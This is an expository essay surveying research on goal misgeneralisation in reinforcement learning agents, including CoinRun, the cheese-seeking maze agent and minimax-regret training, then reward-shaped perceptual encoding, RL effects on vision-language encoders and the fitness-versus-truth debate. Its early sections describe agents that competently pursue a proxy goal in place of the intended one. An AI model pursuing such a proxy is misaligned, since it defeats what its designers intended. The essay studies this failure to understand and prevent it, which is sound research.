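The average favours the policy that ignores the cheese, while minimax regret strongly favours the policy that doesn't. Maximising the worst-case return would also select the second policy here, but it can't separate the two if some levels are impossible. If walls surround the cheese in one level, every policy gets 0 there, so both policies have a worst return of 0. Their regret in that level is also 0, because no policy could do better, so the level doesn't affect the minimax regret comparison.

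Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is ideal for the proxy goal earns a return on the true goal more than $C$ below the best possible. They assume that distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the levels the agent faces after training. In all other levels, every policy that is ideal for the proxy goal is also ideal for the true goal. They also assume that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training finds some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best score on its objective.

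If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, maximising the average return can produce a policy that perfectly pursues the proxy and loses more than $\beta C$ in use. Such a policy loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on distinguishing ones, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$, within the tolerance $\varepsilon$. With $\alpha = 0.001$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\beta = 1$ and $C = 0.9$, the policy could lose over nine tenths of the possible return in use. The theorem doesn't give the probability of this outcome.

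Under minimax regret, every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum loses at most $\varepsilon$ when deployed, whatever the mix of levels. The proof assumes the policy can observe which level it is in. Some policy then has zero regret in every level, so any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each one.

This guarantee requires levels in which the coin is somewhere else and a correct reward in those levels, both of which the original CoinRun training lacked. If the coin is beside the end wall in every available level, "go right" has no regret, and the new objective can't rule it out. The theorem also doesn't establish how hard it is to find a policy with low worst-case regret.

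### Training against an adversary

In practice, the worst level is unknown, so a program called the adversary searches for it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two adversaries, both of which store levels with high estimated regret and train the agent on them repeatedly. The more flexible one, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to its stored levels. They compared both with ordinary training on levels drawn at random. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the underlying supply from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tested 0 and 100%.

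Under ordinary training, the agent needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn to seek the cheese in a corner task like Langosco and colleagues' maze. It needed about the same share in a version of keys and chests. When the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some did at even lower shares. ACCEL succeeded in all three tasks at every share above zero, but only when a separate algorithm solved each maze and supplied the best possible return.

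Without that help, the adversary has to estimate regret by comparing the agent's current return in a level with its best return there so far. In the keys-and-chests task, this made ACCEL worse than ordinary training. The distinguishing levels had only three chests and ten keys, so the agent rarely got a high return by chance. Because its best return stayed low, the estimated regret was also low, and these levels looked unimportant even though the true regret was large.

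The adversaries also performed poorly when distinguishing levels were very rare, because they could store one only after encountering it. When the supply contained none, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner.

### Why the corner comes first

The theorem on average return does not explain why training would find the corner-seeking policy rather than a better one. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, offer an explanation based on simplicity. They trained agents in a grid with no inner walls. In one setting, the cheese was in a random cell in 60% of episodes and in the top left corner in the rest. Early in training, the agent moved up or left at random. It then learned to head reliably for the corner, passing through the cheese if that was on the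 way, and only later learned to go straight to the cheese.

Their theory describes an idealised learner that has experienced $n$ episodes and favours the policy with the lowest value of

$$nG + \lambda \ln n$$

where $G$ is the average regret and $\lambda$ measures the policy's complexity, roughly how precisely training has to set the network's weights to get that return. The average estimates of $\lambda$ were 28, 126 and 329 for the three stages. Suppose heading for the corner has 0.1 more average regret than heading for the cheese (an invented figure). The learner switches when $n/\ln n$ reaches $(329-126)/0.1$, which is after about 20,000 episodes. If levels that distinguish the policies are ten times rarer, the gap in regret falls to 0.01 and the switch takes about 250,000 episodes.

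This would explain why a small share of exceptions can fail even though the better policy exists. But Elliott and colleagues haven't proved that gradient descent behaves like their idealised learner, and the estimates of $\lambda$ varied widely between runs. The rapid rise in $\lambda$ at each change of behaviour is evidence that the two are related.

### A wrong goal, a wrong category or an ordinary failure

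Langosco and colleagues describe the CoinRun agent as capably pursuing the wrong goal. An example from Shah and colleagues shows the appeal of this description. An agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When it was paired with a partner that visited them in a wrong order, it kept following and was penalised repeatedly, although its observations included the penalties. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck. Both are failures to generalise, but the agent behaved competently only in the first.

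Langosco and colleagues make the distinction precise by asking whether a path is more probable for an agent pursuing some reward or for a "device", a fixed table of responses to what is immediately in front of it. In a simple grid, the method gave a path to the goal's old position a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, and a mostly random path a probability of 0.07. But the researchers had scripted these paths, and the calculation is impractical for a game like CoinRun. Their definition also requires a low reward, but they never formally define "low", as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. It is therefore unclear whether an agent that gets 59% of the coins meets the definition.

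*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies a test of intention to the same case, based on whether the agent would behave differently if it were certain to get the coin anyway. The standard agent would still run to the end, so by this test it never intended to get the coin. This result doesn't establish that the agent had a different goal.

The agent may instead have learned the wrong category for the thing that brings reward. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the yellow-line maze. A computer image stores red, green and blue separately, and yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel. An agent that relies on the green channel can't easily detect a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. Given a choice between a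 green line and a yellow gem, many agents chose the line. The apparent preference for colour over shape came largely from which channel an agent happened to rely on, and it could change when only the random seed changed.

Shah and colleagues draw no sharp boundary between learning the wrong goal and learning the wrong category. They count a skin-cancer classifier that responded to rulers in photographs as another case of goal misgeneralisation, with "detect rulers" as the goal. In a classifier, a wrong goal and a wrong category are the same fault in how cues are weighted. In an agent they can differ, because its network might encode the coin as a distinct object even though the agent doesn't move towards it.

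Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the consistent preferences one would expect of an agent with a goal. They trained 108 agents to reach one coloured shape, or two in succession, and then offered each agent pairs of objects in 276 test mazes. They fitted a single score to each object for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often for 89.7% of the pairs not used in the fitting. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second.

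These preferences were consistent, but an agent can have consistent preferences without having a goal in any strong sense. Brown and Young predicted them fairly well by adding up a weight for each colour and shape, much as a classifier adds up evidence. They also trained each agent only once, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that an individual agent could have developed different preferences with another random seed.

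### Evidence that would separate them

The explanations lead to different predictions about CoinRun. In the table, "wrong category" means that the network treats the end wall as the source of reward and doesn't encode the coin as a separate object. "Ordinary failure" means that the network has a habit of moving right, which worked well in training.

| Test | Wrong goal | Wrong category | Ordinary failure |
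|---|---|---|---|
| Put the end of the level on the left | Runs left | Runs left | Runs right or gets stuck |
| Look for the coin's position in the inner layers | Present | Absent | Either |
| Retrain briefly with moved coins | Adapts quickly | Adapts slowly | Depends on the encoding |

The permeable wall was a test of the first kind, and the actor's behaviour fits a habit better than a goal of reaching the end. The same is true of an episode in which Armstrong and colleagues' agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. A reversed level would be a stronger test, though an agent might fail it just because the whole image looks unfamiliar.

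The best evidence about inner layers comes from a maze agent. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, which had been trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese wherever it was. When the researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the most probable action at the key junction changed in 40% of mazes, compared with only 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Changing a single number in one channel often drew the agent to a chosen spot.

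This agent's network encoded the cheese, even though the agent sometimes ignored it. In mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it went to the cheese 71% of the time, and more often when the cheese was close. Location and cheese both influenced its route, which again points to cue weighting. The result may not carry over to CoinRun, because this agent had to find the cheese in an area of 25 squares during training, while the coin in CoinRun was always beside the wall.

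Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation requires that a little retraining be enough to produce the intended behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues come closest to testing this. Their company's proprietary algorithm used unlabelled images from levels with moved coins to generate two possible rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end of the level. A person chose between them. After 100,000 more training steps with the chosen reward, compared with 200 million in the original training, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels and turned back for coins it had passed. Such a quick change suggests that the network already encoded enough about the coin to pursue it. This supports calling the original failure goal misgeneralisation, even if the actor had learned little more than to keep moving right.

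## Paying for accuracy or for value: how people and networks encode tilted lines

The reward seems to have mainly shaped how the CoinRun agent used what it encoded, but a reward can also change the encoding itself. In *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes*, Schaffner, Bao and colleagues (2023) paid people in two different ways for judging the same tilted lines, and the type of payment affected how precisely people perceived the lines. Small neural networks trained on the same task changed in a similar way, and they could earn the full reward only if their early layers changed too.

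### Two payments for one judgement

In each trial, a participant saw two Gabor patches, which are blurred discs of parallel stripes, for 0.6 seconds and had to choose the one whose stripes were closer to a 45° diagonal. In the accuracy condition, the payoff was 15 Swiss francs for a correct choice and nothing for a wrong one. In the value condition, the payoff for the chosen patch rose by 1 franc per degree, from 1 franc for horizontal or vertical stripes to 46 francs for a perfect diagonal. A participant who chose a 20° patch over a 25° one therefore earned 5 francs less. The researchers matched the average payoffs of the two conditions and adjusted the difference between the patches to keep each participant at about 75% correct.

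In both conditions, the best policy is to choose the patch that looks more diagonal. The mushroom app could reduce its expected penalty by warning more often, but here neither "left" nor "right" is the safer answer. Participants therefore can't earn more by shifting a threshold, and have to perceive the stripes more precisely where precision matters most.

Both conditions also used the same mix of stripes. Near-horizontal and near-vertical ones were the most common, as in natural scenes. At an angle $s$, the relative frequency was

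$$f(s) = \frac{1}{1.85 - \cos(4s)}$$

which makes horizontal stripes about 3.4 times as common as diagonal ones.

### Where precision pays

Suppose an observer can distinguish only ten levels of diagonality. The common half of the range, from 0° to 22.5°, contains 80% of all patches, and the rare half contains the other 20%. If both patches fall on the same level, the observer has to guess and is wrong half the time. How many of the ten levels should go to each half? (The numbers are invented, apart from the franc per degree.)

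| Levels for the common half | Levels for the rare half | Errors in 1,000 trials | Francs lost in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 56 | 180 |
| 8 | 2 | 50 | 75 |
| 7 | 3 | 52 | 66 |
| 6 | 4 | 58 | 76 |

Assigning 8 levels to the common half and 2 to the rare half gives the fewest errors. But each level in the rare half is then 11.25° wide, so the observer confuses patches that are 3.75° apart on average, and an error there costs 3.75 francs, compared with 0.94 francs in the common half. Moving one level to the rare half slightly increases the total number of errors, but it makes errors in the rare half less frequent and less costly, which saves about 9 francs.

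If the observer could divide the levels in any proportion, the ratio that minimises errors would equal the ratio of the frequencies, 4 to 1. The ratio that minimises lost francs would be $4^{2/3}$ to 1, or about 2.5 to 1.

Schaffner and colleagues express the same idea with a power-law code:

$$J(s) \propto k \cdot f(s)^q$$

Here $J(s)$ is the precision at angle $s$, measured as Fisher information, which is roughly 1 divided by the variance of the best possible estimate. The capacity $k$ raises or lowers precision at every angle. The exponent $q$ sets how closely precision follows frequency, and at $q = 0$ precision would be the same at every angle. Doubling the density of levels halves the typical error and so quadruples the precision, which is why the exponents in the example double. The best $q$ is 2 for accuracy and 4/3 for value. These figures depend on an assumption about how total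 capacity is limited, but $q$ should be lower for value whatever the assumption.

With the frequencies in the experiment, the accuracy code is 11 times as precise for horizontal stripes as for diagonal ones, and the value code is 5 times as precise. At the same total capacity, switching from the accuracy code to the value code would cut the typical error on diagonal stripes by about 20% and raise it on horizontal ones by about 20%.

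The extra precision goes where mistakes reduce the payoff most, which isn't always where the payoff is highest. Schaffner and colleagues also calculated the best code for a payoff that peaks in the middle of the range, as it might for the saltiness of food. Precision dipped at the peak because the payoff hardly changes there, so confusing two stimuli on either side of it loses almost no reward.

Schaffner and colleagues' first piece of evidence came from the blowfly. The published response curve of contrast-sensitive cells in its retina closely matches the value code, without any fitted parameters. They call this evidence anecdotal because nobody knows how contrast relates to reward for a blowfly.

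### What changed in people

In the first experiment, 25 people trained in both conditions on different days. Their accuracy improved more for diagonal stripes than for horizontal and vertical ones in the value condition, but not in the accuracy condition. General practice would have raised precision at every angle, and so raised $k$. But in the fitted model, $k$ stayed flat during value training while $q$ fell by 0.29. By the end, $q$ was 0.38 lower than in the accuracy condition, a little over half of the 0.67 that the theory predicts.

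These choices could still reflect a change in how people compared the two patches. Participants therefore also did a task before and after training in which they rotated one patch to match another. This task involved no choice between patches, and participants didn't know beforehand that they would repeat it after training. After value training, but not accuracy training, their settings varied less for diagonal stripes and more for horizontal and vertical ones.

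A second experiment, with 61 people, tested whether the change depended on where the patches appeared. Each person trained in only one condition, with patches in either the upper or the lower half of the screen, and then did the matching task in both halves. Value training produced the same pattern, but only in the trained locations. This suggests that the change occurs early in visual processing, because early visual areas of the brain keep a map of the visual field, while later decision circuits should apply what they learn to any location.

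The statistical evidence for the matching results is fairly weak. In each of the main comparisons, the estimated probability that the effect ran in the opposite direction was about 4%, which is similar to a barely significant result in a one-sided test.

The theory also assumes that both patches are random draws from $f(s)$, but the researchers chose the second patch to keep the task difficult. If the gap between the patches had been the same at every angle, every error would have reduced the reward by the same amount, and the same code would have been best in both conditions. The size of the expected effect therefore depends on how the gap varied with angle.

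Schaffner and colleagues studied how precisely people perceive, whereas experiments on wishful seeing test whether people see more of what pays well. They suggest that attention, controlled by later brain areas, could quickly adjust early visual processing. They don't claim that the eye or the visual cortex rewired itself within a session.

Precision can also shift without any reward. *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* (2025) reports that tilted lines around a patch change how precisely people encode the patch, and explains this as a way to transmit more information about natural scenes. That can't explain the difference between the two payment conditions, because both used the same mix of stripes.

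In a related experiment, *Rational inattention in mice*, Grujic, Brus and colleagues (2022) trained seven mice to turn a wheel towards the more vertical of two striped patterns. The mice received milkshake for a correct choice and nothing for a wrong one. The amount of milkshake was fixed in one condition, larger for more vertical patterns in another, and larger for more horizontal patterns in a third. In the third condition, the correct pattern always had the smaller reward, so mice that chose the pattern with the larger reward would have failed. The mice followed the rule in all three conditions, and Grujic and colleagues conclude that they adjusted their sensory precision to earn more milkshake. The two studies come from overlapping teams, so an independent replication would be useful.

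### Four noisy numbers

The experiments with people can't show whether the early change was necessary. Perhaps people could have earned just as much if later circuits had worked from an encoding designed for accuracy. Schaffner and colleagues tested this in neural networks, where they could control each layer.

Their network received images of the two patches. An encoder turned each image into four numbers with random noise added, and later layers used these numbers to choose a patch. Training minimised

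$$\text{expected reward loss} + \beta \times I$$

In the accuracy condition, the expected reward loss was the probability of choosing the wrong patch. In the value condition, it was that probability multiplied by the difference in diagonality between the patches. The second term, $I$, measures how much the encoder's output depends on the image. It is zero if every image produces the same distribution of numbers, in which case the later layers receive no information about the stripes. A larger $\beta$ penalizes this dependence more heavily, so the encoder drops the least useful distinctions between images. This limit is called an information bottleneck.

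Noise makes the limit binding. Suppose an encoder with only one output gives 0.2 on average for one patch and 0.4 for another, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Even an ideal comparison of the two outputs would pick the right patch only 56% of the time, and later layers can't improve on that.

After training, both kinds of network encoded near-horizontal and near-vertical stripes more precisely than diagonal ones, even though neither objective rewarded them for estimating an angle correctly. The difference was smaller in the networks trained for value. As the theory predicts, they were more precise on diagonals and less precise on the common angles than the networks trained for accuracy. The pattern also appeared in the encoder when the researchers moved the bottleneck to the decision layer, so a capacity limit can affect how the encoder represents angles even when the limit is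 elsewhere in the network.

### Freezing the encoder

Schaffner and colleagues trained a network for accuracy, froze everything up to and including the encoder, and retrained only the later layers with the value payoffs. The network lost more reward than one trained for value from the start, and making the later layers larger didn't help. When the researchers let the encoder change as well, the retrained network fully matched the one trained for value from the start. All the networks in this comparison chose the correct patch equally often, so they differed only in how much reward they lost through their errors.

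The ten-level observer shows why the later layers couldn't compensate. An observer with the 8-to-2 division has only two levels for the rare half. If two patches fall on the same level, later processing can't tell them apart, so the observer keeps losing 75 francs in 1,000 trials when a loss of 66 is possible.

This disadvantage almost disappears with more capacity. If the observer had 100 levels, a division designed for accuracy would lose 0.75 francs in 1,000 trials, compared with 0.65 for the best division for value. If the encoder discarded nothing, sufficiently powerful later layers could follow either objective equally well. Last-layer retraining worked on the bird classifiers for a similar reason, because their frozen layers still encoded the birds clearly.

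The frozen-encoder result therefore applies to systems that have to discard task-relevant information. For a network with spare capacity, the theory gives no reason why a new reward must change the early layers. They may still change, because gradient descent normally adjusts every layer that isn't frozen, even when it doesn't need to.

### Reward training in vision-language models

Large vision-language models have a vision encoder that turns an image into features, a small projector that converts those features, and a language model that writes the answer. To test whether reward training at the output affects the vision encoder, Song, Yun and colleagues compared two ways of training a complete model in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2026, first released in 2025). Both used the same 20,000 image questions, each with a preferred and a rejected response.

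In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the preferred response. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. Researchers usually count DPO as reinforcement learning, although the model doesn't try out answers or receive a numerical reward.

Song and colleagues then detached the vision encoder and projector and tested them without the language model. They trained a linear classifier on the features to distinguish ImageNet classes. Depending on the model, accuracy was up to about 2 percentage points higher after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning. A small classifier that labelled each part of an image also did slightly better with the DPO encoders, by 1.1 points in one case. In maps of the training signal, the strongest signals under DPO reached the parts of the image that mattered for the question,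 while those under supervised fine-tuning were more scattered, which may explain the difference.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that DPO has an advantage in this comparison because it also learns from the rejected responses. They ran a smaller test with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to see whether other kinds of reinforcement learning have the same effect. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to a question, and training reinforces those with above-average rewards. The encoder again scored about 2 points higher on ImageNet.

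They also ran a test similar to the frozen-encoder test. They attached different versions of one vision encoder to a new language model and trained the combination, usually with the encoder frozen. The table shows average scores on 16 benchmarks.

| Earlier training of the vision encoder | Encoder frozen | Encoder also trained |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4 | 54.5 |
| Supervised training with a language model | 54.6 | – |
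| The same, but with DPO at the end | 55.6 | 55.2 |

Unfreezing the original encoder removed about two thirds of its 3.2-point disadvantage, which resembles Schaffner and colleagues' result. But most of that disadvantage has little to do with reward, since supervised training alone had already raised the score by 2.2 points and DPO added only 1.0. Training the new language model on more data also reduced the frozen original encoder's disadvantage from 3.2 to 2.3 points. So the later layers could compensate for at least part of the gap, which they couldn't do in the network with a bottleneck.

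Later studies found most of the effect deeper in the model. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model with GRPO to play simple games and fitted probes at 11 points during training. In one game, the player must cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. A probe on the vision encoder identified the number of holes in an image with 66% to 69% accuracy throughout training, with no upward trend. The accuracy of a probe on a middle layer of the language model rose from 81% to 92%. The language model's attention to the image also increased slightly during training. Adding a fixed amount of attention to the image in the model before GRPO training raised its accuracy at counting holes from 29% to 34%, so attention probably explains part of the improvement.

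These figures also show that probe accuracy depends on how easy the information is to read as well as on how much there is. The language model receives the image only through the vision encoder, so its middle layer can't contain more information about the holes than the encoder's output does. Yet the probe was more accurate in the middle layer, even before training. Song and colleagues' gain of 2 points could therefore mean that the encoder retained more of the image or just that it made the same information easier to read. Conversely, Zhang and colleagues point out that stable probe accuracy doesn't prove that the encoder stayed the same.

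The training task may explain some of the disagreement. *Same or Not?* (2025) trained a Qwen model on a dataset that requires fine visual distinctions, and its vision encoder became better suited to fine-grained classification, such as identifying bird species. Learning to count holes on a small grid may require less change to the encoder.

In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) froze different thirds of a model's layers during reinforcement learning. With the early third frozen, the model scored 2 points higher than with nothing frozen on each of their three measures (vision, reasoning and the link between them). They conclude that the gains depend on changes in the middle and late layers. Their figures only partly support this, because the model with frozen late layers still scored 34 on reasoning, the same as the fully trained model and up from 26 before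 reinforcement learning. Even so, the early layers mattered much less here than in Schaffner and colleagues' network.

### Images with two readings

None of these comparisons tested how reward training affects the way a model classifies an ambiguous image. The questions in Song and colleagues' 16 main benchmarks are about things like charts, documents and the positions of objects, and each has a correct answer. The closest test was an additional benchmark, HallusionBench, which covers hallucinations and visual illusions. The DPO models scored 5 to 8 points higher than the supervised ones on its main accuracy measure, but it also scores answers as right or wrong. Both training methods also aimed to favour the better response, whereas Schaffner and colleagues compared rewarding accuracy with rewarding value.

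Other researchers have tested models on ambiguous images without varying the training. *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (2026) tested five LLaVA models on the duck-rabbit, a drawing that people can see as either animal, and found that a small rotation could change which animal the models favoured. Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, searched one such model for internal features associated with each reading. For 50 of 69 ambiguous images, the vision encoder represented both readings at once, although a caption might mention only one.

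Agate then strengthened the features for one reading inside the encoder. This changed some captions from duck to rabbit, but it never changed the reading of drawings that can be seen as either a young or an old woman. At least for those drawings, the layers after the vision encoder determine the reading. A reward that favoured one reading could therefore change the caption by changing only those later layers, while the encoder still represented both readings.

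## One goal or many: which distinctions a system keeps

The networks that judged tilted lines lost some distinctions because their encoders had little capacity. Engineers sometimes discard distinctions on purpose, since an agent learns faster when it has fewer situations to learn about. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2019) tests how well such a simplification works when the task changes.

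### A lock with a useless dial

In one example, a combination lock has three dials, each showing a digit from 0 to 4. One action turns the left dial by a step and another turns the middle dial. The right dial is broken and spins at random. The agent earns a reward when the left and middle dials both show 4. The lock has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 states, but the agent can merge all states that differ only in the right dial, which leaves 25. Anything it learns in one state then applies immediately to the four states merged with it.

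This merging is a reward-predictive representation, which means that the merged state is enough to predict the rewards of any sequence of actions. If $\phi(s)$ is the merged state that contains $s$, there must be a function $g_t$ for every length $t$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_t] = g_t(\phi(s), a_1, \dots, a_t)$$

for every state and every sequence of actions, including foolish ones.

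A value-based representation merges more states than a reward-predictive one. It treats two states as one if each action has the same value in both, assuming that the agent acts optimally afterwards. For example, (1, 3) denotes a lock with the left dial at 1 and the middle dial at 3. Both (1, 3) and (2, 2) are four turns from the reward, and turning either dial brings the reward one turn closer, so the value-based representation merges them. The reward-predictive one keeps them separate, because three turns of the left dial and one of the middle dial earn the reward from (1, 3) but not from (2, 2).

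Lehnert and Littman reused both representations on new locks. In the first, the rewarded combination was (2, 3) and the left dial turned the other way, but the right dial was still broken. The agent with the reward-predictive representation learned almost as fast as one with a hand-made rule to ignore the right dial, and faster than one that kept all 125 states separate. The agent with the value-based representation never found the best policy because it couldn't distinguish (1, 3), where it needed to turn the left dial, from (2, 2), where it needed to turn the middle dial.

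In the second new lock, the middle dial was broken and the right dial mattered. The reward-predictive representation still ignored the right dial, and the agent learned more slowly than it would have without any merging.

The advantage over representations chosen for reward alone also appears in tasks other than locks. Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020), in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, tried every way of merging the states of nine-state tasks. They selected the 5% that earned the most reward in one task and the 5% that best predicted its reward sequences, then tested both groups on related tasks. The reward-predictive group earned more on average. In one task, moving right was always the best action, so an agent could merge all nine states into one and still act perfectly. That representation was useless once the best direction depended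 on the agent's position. Keeping all nine states apart always allowed the best policy, so merging gains speed at the risk of losing a distinction that a later task needs.

### When an agent can manage without the missing digit

A lost distinction doesn't always matter, even if a new task depends on it. Lehnert, Frank and Littman (2022), in *Reward-Predictive Clustering*, built a lock with ten digits per dial and showed it to an agent as images of handwritten digits. Their method correctly sorted the images into 100 merged states that ignored the broken right dial. They then froze this representation and gave the agent a lock whose left dial was broken, so that the middle and right dials both had to show 9.

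The agent couldn't see the right digit, yet it learned much faster than an agent that started from scratch. It learned to turn the middle dial to 9, which it could see, and then to keep turning the right dial until the reward came. The same approach would in principle solve the second of the earlier locks, so the slow learning there was probably due more to the learning method than to missing information.

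A classifier usually can't make up for an encoding that represents two classes identically. If its task is to name the right digit, it has one attempt, and no policy can distinguish a 3 from a 9 when both have the same encoding.

### The argument that fitness beats truth

Animals may be a similar case, since natural selection rewards survival and reproduction. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman, the mathematician Chetan Prakash and their colleagues argue that it favours senses that merge everything with the same payoff over senses that represent the world accurately. They compare perception to a computer desktop, whose icons are useful but look nothing like the circuits they control.

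*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2017) compares two strategies for choosing a territory from the same sensory signals. The "truth" strategy finds the most probable state of the world for each signal and picks the territory where that state has the highest payoff. The "fitness-only" strategy averages the payoff over all the states that could have caused each signal and picks the territory with the highest average.

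Suppose, using invented numbers, that a medium amount of water is worth 10, and far too little or far too much is worth 0. A territory that looks light has a 40% chance of a medium amount, a 30% chance of far too little and a 30% chance of far too much. A territory that looks dark always has slightly too little, which is worth 6. The truth strategy estimates that the light territory has a medium amount, compares 10 with 6 and chooses light, which gets it 4 on average. The fitness-only strategy compares 4 with 6 and chooses dark. Because it always picks the option with the highest expected payoff, it can't do worse on average when both strategies face the same choice. Standard results in evolutionary game theory describe when the strategy with higher payoffs takes over a population.

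This result is about decisions, like the mushroom app's low threshold for warnings. Both strategies use the same fixed map from the world to sensory signals, and the fitness-only strategy also relies on correct probabilities for the states of the world. The theorem doesn't by itself show that the senses should merge different states.

*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary creature that sees only two shades of grey and eats a substance called "stuph". If more stuph is always better, the creature does best by seeing light grey for large amounts and dark grey for small ones. If a medium amount is best, it does better by seeing light grey for medium amounts and dark grey for both extremes, so its perception no longer preserves the order of the amounts.

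They also prove that order-preserving payoff functions are rare. With $n$ possible amounts and $m$ possible payoffs, the share of payoff functions that preserve or exactly reverse the order is about

$$\frac{2\binom{n+m-2}{m-1}}{m^n-(m-1)^n}$$

counting only functions that reach the highest payoff for at least one amount. For ten amounts and ten payoffs, this is about 1 in 67,000, and it approaches zero as the numbers grow.

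The count gives equal weight to every function, including those in which the payoff varies randomly from one amount to the next. An animal facing such a function would gain little from sensing the amount. Prakash and colleagues reply that any other weighting would need a justification from the theory of natural selection. Their argument doesn't depend entirely on the count, however. Oxygen's payoff function, for example, is smooth but doesn't preserve order, because both low and high concentrations are harmful.

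The more serious limitation is that the argument fixes the payoff function in advance. As Hoffman and Singh (2012) had also argued, payoffs depend on the organism, its state and its action. Prakash and colleagues show this with eucalyptus leaves, which feed a hungry koala, are worth nothing to a well-fed koala looking for a mate, and poison a hungry person. But their argument then holds the organism, state and action constant. A koala's state and actions change many times a day, so the same eyes have to serve it under many different payoffs.

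### Many payoffs, one way of seeing

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) bases its reply on this point. It describes a frog whose eggs survive only in moderately salty pools, but whose best food lives in fresh water. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of pool. From the freshest to the saltiest, their payoffs (again invented) are 0, 10, 10 and 0 for eggs and 10, 4, 1 and 0 for food. The frog sees only two colours and picks a random pool of whichever colour is better for its current goal.

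| What the frog's two colours separate | Eggs | Food | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle two pools from the freshest and saltiest | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Freshest pool from the other three | 6.7 | 10 | 16.7 |

The first frog does better if only eggs matter, but worse once food counts equally, because it can't tell the freshest water from the saltiest. The second frog's colours follow the order of saltiness, with a single boundary between them.

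Berke and colleagues tested the idea with simulated evolution. The world contained 11 ordered amounts of a resource, and each agent saw every amount as either red or green. An agent's perception counted as veridical, or accurate, if a single boundary separated the reds from the greens. Only about 1% of the possible colourings meet this condition, so nearly all of the random starting population perceived the world inaccurately.

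Each generation had 1,000 agents and lasted 100 rounds. In each round, the agents chose among 2 to 11 amounts, with a payoff function drawn at random from a fixed set. They knew which function applied and chose the colour with the highest expected payoff, but their colours stayed the same whatever the function. Agents with higher total payoffs had more offspring, and each of an offspring's 11 colours had a 0.1% chance of switching. There were 1,000 simulations for each set size, from 1 function to 2,000. The sets excluded functions that only rose or only fell, since those automatically favour accurate perception.

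After 1,500 generations with a single payoff function, the most common colouring was accurate in only 8% of simulations, which largely reproduces the result Hoffman's group reported. This rose to 12% with five payoff functions, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000.

Accuracy depends more on the variety of goals than on their number. Randomly drawn functions are often similar, which may explain why hundreds seemed necessary. In a second set of simulations, Berke and colleagues used only two functions and varied how much they overlapped. When the two were almost identical, about 10% of the simulations produced accurate perception. The figure rose to 91% at an overlap of about 50%, and to 100% at about 10%.

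"Accurate" is a modest standard here. Most of the winning agents saw the five lowest amounts as one colour and the six highest as the other, or the reverse. This preserved the order of the amounts but little detail, so the agents couldn't tell an amount of 1 from an amount of 5. Berke and colleagues also point out that a system with more perceptual dimensions than tasks could dedicate a dimension to each task and still be inaccurate.

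Their argument also requires perception to stay fixed while goals change. They cite visual illusions, which persist even when people know the truth, but acknowledge that the claim is controversial. The value-weighted encoding of tilted lines suggests that rewards can adjust perception somewhat, though in that case they changed its precision rather than creating a new set of categories for each goal.

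Worden (2024), in *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, objects to Hoffman's position on different grounds, arguing that fitness beats truth only when an animal has very few actions to choose from. An animal that moves through space has so many possible movements, Worden argues, that it needs an accurate model of its surroundings.

### The price of a merger

Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, turns the dispute into a formula. Suppose an encoding merges two states of the world, which occur with frequencies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and the system has to estimate the payoff $f$ of each state for many different tasks. The merger adds an average squared error of

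$$\frac{\pi_1\pi_2}{\pi_1+\pi_2}\;\mathbb{E}_f\big[(f(w_1)-f(w_2))^2\big]$$

where the average is over tasks, weighted by how common or important they are. If each state occurs 10% of the time and their payoffs differ by 10 in every task, the merger costs 5. If they differ in only one task in a hundred, it costs 0.05, and if they never differ it costs nothing.

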